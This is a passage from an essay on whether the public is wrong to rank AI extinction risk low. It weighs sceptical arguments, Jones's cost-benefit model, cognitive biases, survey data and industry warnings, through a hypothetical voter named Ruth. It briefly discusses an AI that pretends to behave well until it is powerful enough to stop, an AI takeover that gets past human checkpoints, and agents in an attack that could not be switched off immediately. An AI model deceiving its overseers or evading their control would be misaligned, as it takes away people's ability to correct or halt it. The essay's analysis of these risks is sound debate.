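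Campaigners can talk about both present harms and catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe did not make people less worried about present harms. Engagious recommends a script that starts with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moves on to the Hugging Face attack, and ends with catastrophe. Concern for children can also be concern about catastrophe. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes parents who wondered whether AI could end humanity before their children grew up. The Seismic Foundation, ControlAI and PauseAI signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside trade unions and parents' groups.

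None of this shows whether people won over by a message about one danger, job loss or extinction, would also support action on the other. Researchers could test this by asking people to sign a petition for a law that limits the most powerful AI and pays to retrain workers. Each person would be randomly assigned to read an introduction about either jobs or extinction. Three months later, the researchers could tell everyone that politicians had offered to keep the retraining but drop the limits, and ask them to write to their representative. If the people who had read about jobs were content with the offer, their signatures would have been of little use to anyone trying to prevent extinction.

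## Is the public making a mistake?

Campaigners test messages on people like Ruth because they assume she should be more alarmed. She could answer that some experts think the danger is remote, that she can't do anything about it, and that many of the warnings come from companies she doesn't trust. These may be good reasons to stay calm, even if they aren't why she is calm.

### The case that AI is normal

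In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail against the claimed stakes. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will change society over decades. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean trivial. A new ability has little effect until companies build products with it and people reorganise their work around them. Electricity had little effect on productivity figures for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to learn to redesign their buildings around production lines.

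The need for safety slows progress too. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human within hours. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but developing them took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can injure or kill people.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the same caution protects people from an AI with the wrong goal. In one thought experiment, an AI that has to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources. They reply that nobody would give a system so much power before it had proved itself on smaller jobs. If a robot stole paperclips from a shop because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. An AI might also behave well only until it had enough power to stop pretending, but they regard this as an engineering problem that developers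 can work on.

The attack on Hugging Face is mixed evidence for this argument. OpenAI couldn't switch its agents off immediately, because it didn't know about the attack at first. But the damage was small, and a supporter of Narayanan and Kapoor could call the attack the kind of early failure that engineers learn from. People who fear extinction from AI doubt that later failures will also be small.

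In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They doubt that it can do so yet, because AI is much better at tasks with answers that are easy to check than at open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. But they think adapting to AI will require "dramatic institutional change". So even these sceptics would want the public to pay attention to AI, though more to its effects on work and government than to the risk of extinction.

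The sceptics worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting by itself. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that criminals can use AI without waiting decades for society to reorganise itself, and that schools, hospitals and power grids face a real risk of attack. Much of the public already ranks these dangers the same way, since more Americans told Quinnipiac that they feared misuse than AI acting by itself.

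*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues specifically against treating extinction as a priority. It points out that species have wiped out others by competing with them for resources, hunting them or changing their environment, and that AI cannot yet do any of these by itself. People supply its electricity and chips, so a superintelligent AI would have a reason to keep them alive. Before it could do without them, somebody would have to automate mines, power stations, chip factories and the shipping between them. People could intervene at each of these points, which the researchers call checkpoints.

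*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* replies that most of these checkpoints come too late, because a superintelligent AI could make money on the financial markets and persuade people to build whatever it needed. The most useful checkpoint is the decision whether to build such an AI, and a checkpoint is only useful if somebody is paying attention when it arrives. Richards and colleagues give people a reason not to panic yet, but their argument doesn't justify ignoring the issue.

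### A small chance of a very large loss

Even an unlikely danger can deserve a lot of attention if it would kill everyone. The economist Charles Jones makes this case in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), using the methods that governments apply to ordinary safety rules. He notes that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of a year's economic output during Covid, a disease that killed roughly 0.3 per cent of those at risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. On that basis, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country produces per person in a year.

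Jones then supposes that AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in about ten years. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending one full year's output would remove a quarter of it. In his model, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of national output every year. He counts only people alive today, so the result doesn't depend on the trillions of future lives that much of the public leaves out. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption each year to avoid the danger, even with the low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics.

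But the recommendation can fall to nothing if the risk is smaller. Spending is worthwhile in Jones's model only if the following product is greater than 1:

share of the removable risk that a year's output would remove × years available × value of removing that risk, in years of output

With Jones's main assumptions, this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the last number falls to 0.06 and the product to 0.3, so the best amount to spend is zero. The best amount is also zero if the risk is 1 per cent but the spending is one-fifth as effective. Jones tried ten million combinations of assumptions. The average recommendation was to spend 8.1 per cent of output, but in a third of cases the recommendation was to spend nothing.

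Two sensible people could disagree completely about policy because one puts the risk at one in a hundred and the other at one in a thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can tell which estimate is right. An insurer can count past car crashes and a poker player can calculate the odds, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count and no reliable model of one. Estimates are therefore personal judgements, and they often differ by more than a factor of ten.

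Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophe from a misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements effectively ruled it out. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects the idea that such risks deserve low priority. The asteroid example seems to support the group, since astronomers took the risk seriously enough to keep measuring. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree, because they also want more research. They mainly object to restricting people's freedom on the basis of such uncertain numbers.

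Restrictions could also do harm. The American government once limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some, yet encryption later made online banking possible. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that limits on who can have powerful AI would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if the limits failed. They would rather improve defences where criminals might attack. In Jones's model, spending can only reduce the risk, so the model does not account for policies that make things worse.

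Richards and colleagues compare concern about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is too terrible to accept. If extinction is infinitely bad, then any chance of it outweighs everything else. The comparison is a good objection to anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, but Jones gives each life a finite value. In his model, doing nothing is the best choice when the danger is small enough.

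### Why bias can't settle the argument

Ruth may be calm because she can't picture the disaster, because she has got used to AI, or because her colleagues are calm. None of these explanations is evidence that a disaster is coming. The writer C. S. Lewis invented the word "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining why they made the mistake. People who study the public's calm about AI can easily fall into this habit, since psychology offers an explanation for almost any opinion.

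Psychology also offers explanations for alarm. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would break off relations. The second group gave the higher estimate because the extra detail made the story more convincing, even though two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone.

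A detailed account of an AI takeover could have the same effect. If it has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only an 11 per cent chance of coming true (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). But a sceptic who does this calculation can underestimate the overall risk, because there may be many other routes to disaster.

People also tend to become more extreme when they talk to others who agree with them. In 2005, researchers asked small groups of liberals in Boulder, Colorado, and small groups of conservatives in Colorado Springs to discuss climate change and other issues. Afterwards the liberals were more in favour of a climate treaty and the conservatives were more against it. People who work on AI risk with mostly worried colleagues may become more alarmed in the same way. Sceptics have like-minded colleagues too, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe both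 sides as "entrenched camps".

Research on bias still helps us judge whether other people's reactions are evidence about the danger of AI. If the teachers in Ruth's staff room would be calm whether or not AI was dangerous, their calm should not reassure her. The same goes for the fears of a group that would be alarmed either way, which should not worry her. She would have to look at the evidence about AI itself, which is where Yudkowsky told critics to start.

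### What Ruth's attention is worth

Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that most voters have little reason to study politics, because a single vote hardly ever decides an election. Economists call this rational ignorance. It may excuse Ruth's inattention to AI, depending on whom she cares about.

Suppose Ruth could spend 50 hours learning about AI and writing to her MP. If her time is worth $20 an hour, those hours are worth $1,000. Suppose also that her efforts have a one in ten million chance of bringing about a policy that lowers everyone's risk of death by one percentage point, from 10 per cent to 9. That reduction is worth $100,000 to each person on Jones's figures, while the other numbers are invented.

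| Whose lives Ruth counts | Value of the policy | Value of a one in ten million chance of it |
|---|---|---|
| Only her own | $100,000 | 1 cent |
| Everyone in Britain (about 70 million people) | $7 trillion | $700,000 |
| Everyone in the world (about 8 billion people) | $800 trillion | $80 million |

If Ruth thought only of herself, she would be spending $1,000 to gain a cent. Counting her father too would make it two cents. But if she counted everyone in the world, her 50 hours would be worth $80 million, and the effort would be worthwhile even if she cared about each stranger only one eighty-thousandth as much as she cares about herself. Derek Parfit used similar reasoning in 1984 to argue that voting can make sense for people who care about others.

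This assumes that Ruth knows which policy to ask for. If she thinks a policy is as likely to raise the risk by one point as to lower it by one, the expected benefit is zero, however many people she counts. Fifty hours of reading would help only if it let her do better than guess, and people who have spent years on the subject still disagree. Measures that both sides support would be a safer choice. Narayanan and Kapoor favour protection for whistleblowers and rules that make companies report dangerous incidents, and many people who fear extinction want both.

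Ruth could do the same calculation for pandemics, nuclear war and many other threats, and her free time is limited. The calculation gives her a reason to pay some attention to the world's largest dangers, but it doesn't show that AI should come first. Still, a choice that makes sense for each person can be bad for everyone. If millions of people leave AI to somebody else, politicians will hear mainly from those who have money at stake.

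### More cautious than the experts

On many questions about AI, the public is already more worried than the experts. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares survey answers from the second half of 2024 by 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts who had written papers or given talks for AI conferences.

| Percentage who | Public | AI experts |
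|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17 | 56 |
| Are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51 | 15 |
| Think AI will harm them personally | 43 | 15 |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64 | 39 |

Majorities of both groups, about six in ten members of the public and 56 per cent of the experts, worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would do too much. In at least one area, the experts were gloomier than the public. Sixty-two per cent of them expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 per cent of the public.

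These answers make it hard to claim that the public is calm because it doesn't listen to experts. But none of these questions was about extinction. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. A researcher who thought AI had a 90 per cent chance of curing diseases and a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity could still expect its overall effect to be positive. The experts also answered almost two years before the warnings of 2026, so they may be less optimistic now.

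The public's caution may not achieve much if people rank AI below most other issues. In 1983 the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared changes in American opinion and policy between 1935 and 1979. When both changed, policy moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and most often when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. In 2012 Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips studied 39 policies across the American states and found that states did what the majority wanted only about half the time, and that salience was one of the strongest influences on whether they did.

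Companies in particular may benefit when the public pays little attention to an issue. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied struggles over the rules for company takeovers in Europe and Japan. He argued that managers usually got their way while voters paid little attention, and that their advantage shrank when the public came to care about the subject.

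These studies can't fully separate the effect of salience from other causes, because voters often rank an issue highly after politicians start fighting over it. Still, they suggest that nine in ten Americans could keep telling pollsters they want guardrails for AI without getting them. Opponents of data centres, who cared enough to turn up and vote on one local question, usually won.

### Warnings from people who sell AI

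Ruth has good reason to be suspicious when a company warns her about its own product. The company is also telling investors how powerful the product is, and strict rules may hurt smaller rivals more than the market leader. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* answers that companies usually play down the dangers of what they sell, as tobacco companies did, and that talk of extinction is a risky way to attract money because it invites regulation. It adds that many academics, who have less to gain, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. One of the philosophers and researchers who wrote the paper works for a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, so this defence also comes partly from an interested party.

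How much a warning should worry Ruth depends on whether the companies would have given it anyway. She starts by thinking that disaster has a 10 per cent chance. Suppose she believes that companies would issue such warnings 80 per cent of the time if disaster was coming and 40 per cent of the time if it wasn't. Her estimate should then rise to about 18 per cent:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.18

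If she thinks companies would give the warning equally often whether or not AI is dangerous, her estimate should stay at 10 per cent. It should fall only if she thinks they are more likely to warn of disaster when there is no danger, and it is hard to see why they would be. So distrust can justify ignoring a warning, but not concluding that AI is safe.

Many experts share the distrust. McClain and colleagues found that 60 per cent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at companies. If this distrust is justified, it is another reason for concern, because a careless company is more likely to build something dangerous. Someone who distrusts the companies should want outsiders to test their systems, whether or not the warnings are sincere.

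### Errors on any view

Some of the public's mistakes about AI would be mistakes even if AI turned out to be harmless. Some people expect humanity to go extinct soon but don't expect to die themselves. Others treat a helpful chatbot as proof that far more powerful systems will be safe, or assume progress is slow because each improvement is small.

The voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely but ranked other issues higher are also inconsistent if they meant what they said and thought politicians could reduce the danger, though feeling no fear is not in itself a mistake.

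Whether the public should rank AI higher, or accept large sacrifices to make it safer, depends on how large the risk is and whether anyone can reduce it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people are sensible to worry more about jobs, inequality and the misuse of AI than about extinction. But if Ruth's estimate of one in ten is right and governments could lower that risk, the Americans who rank AI 29th out of 39 issues are making a very serious mistake, even though hardly any of them could correct it alone.
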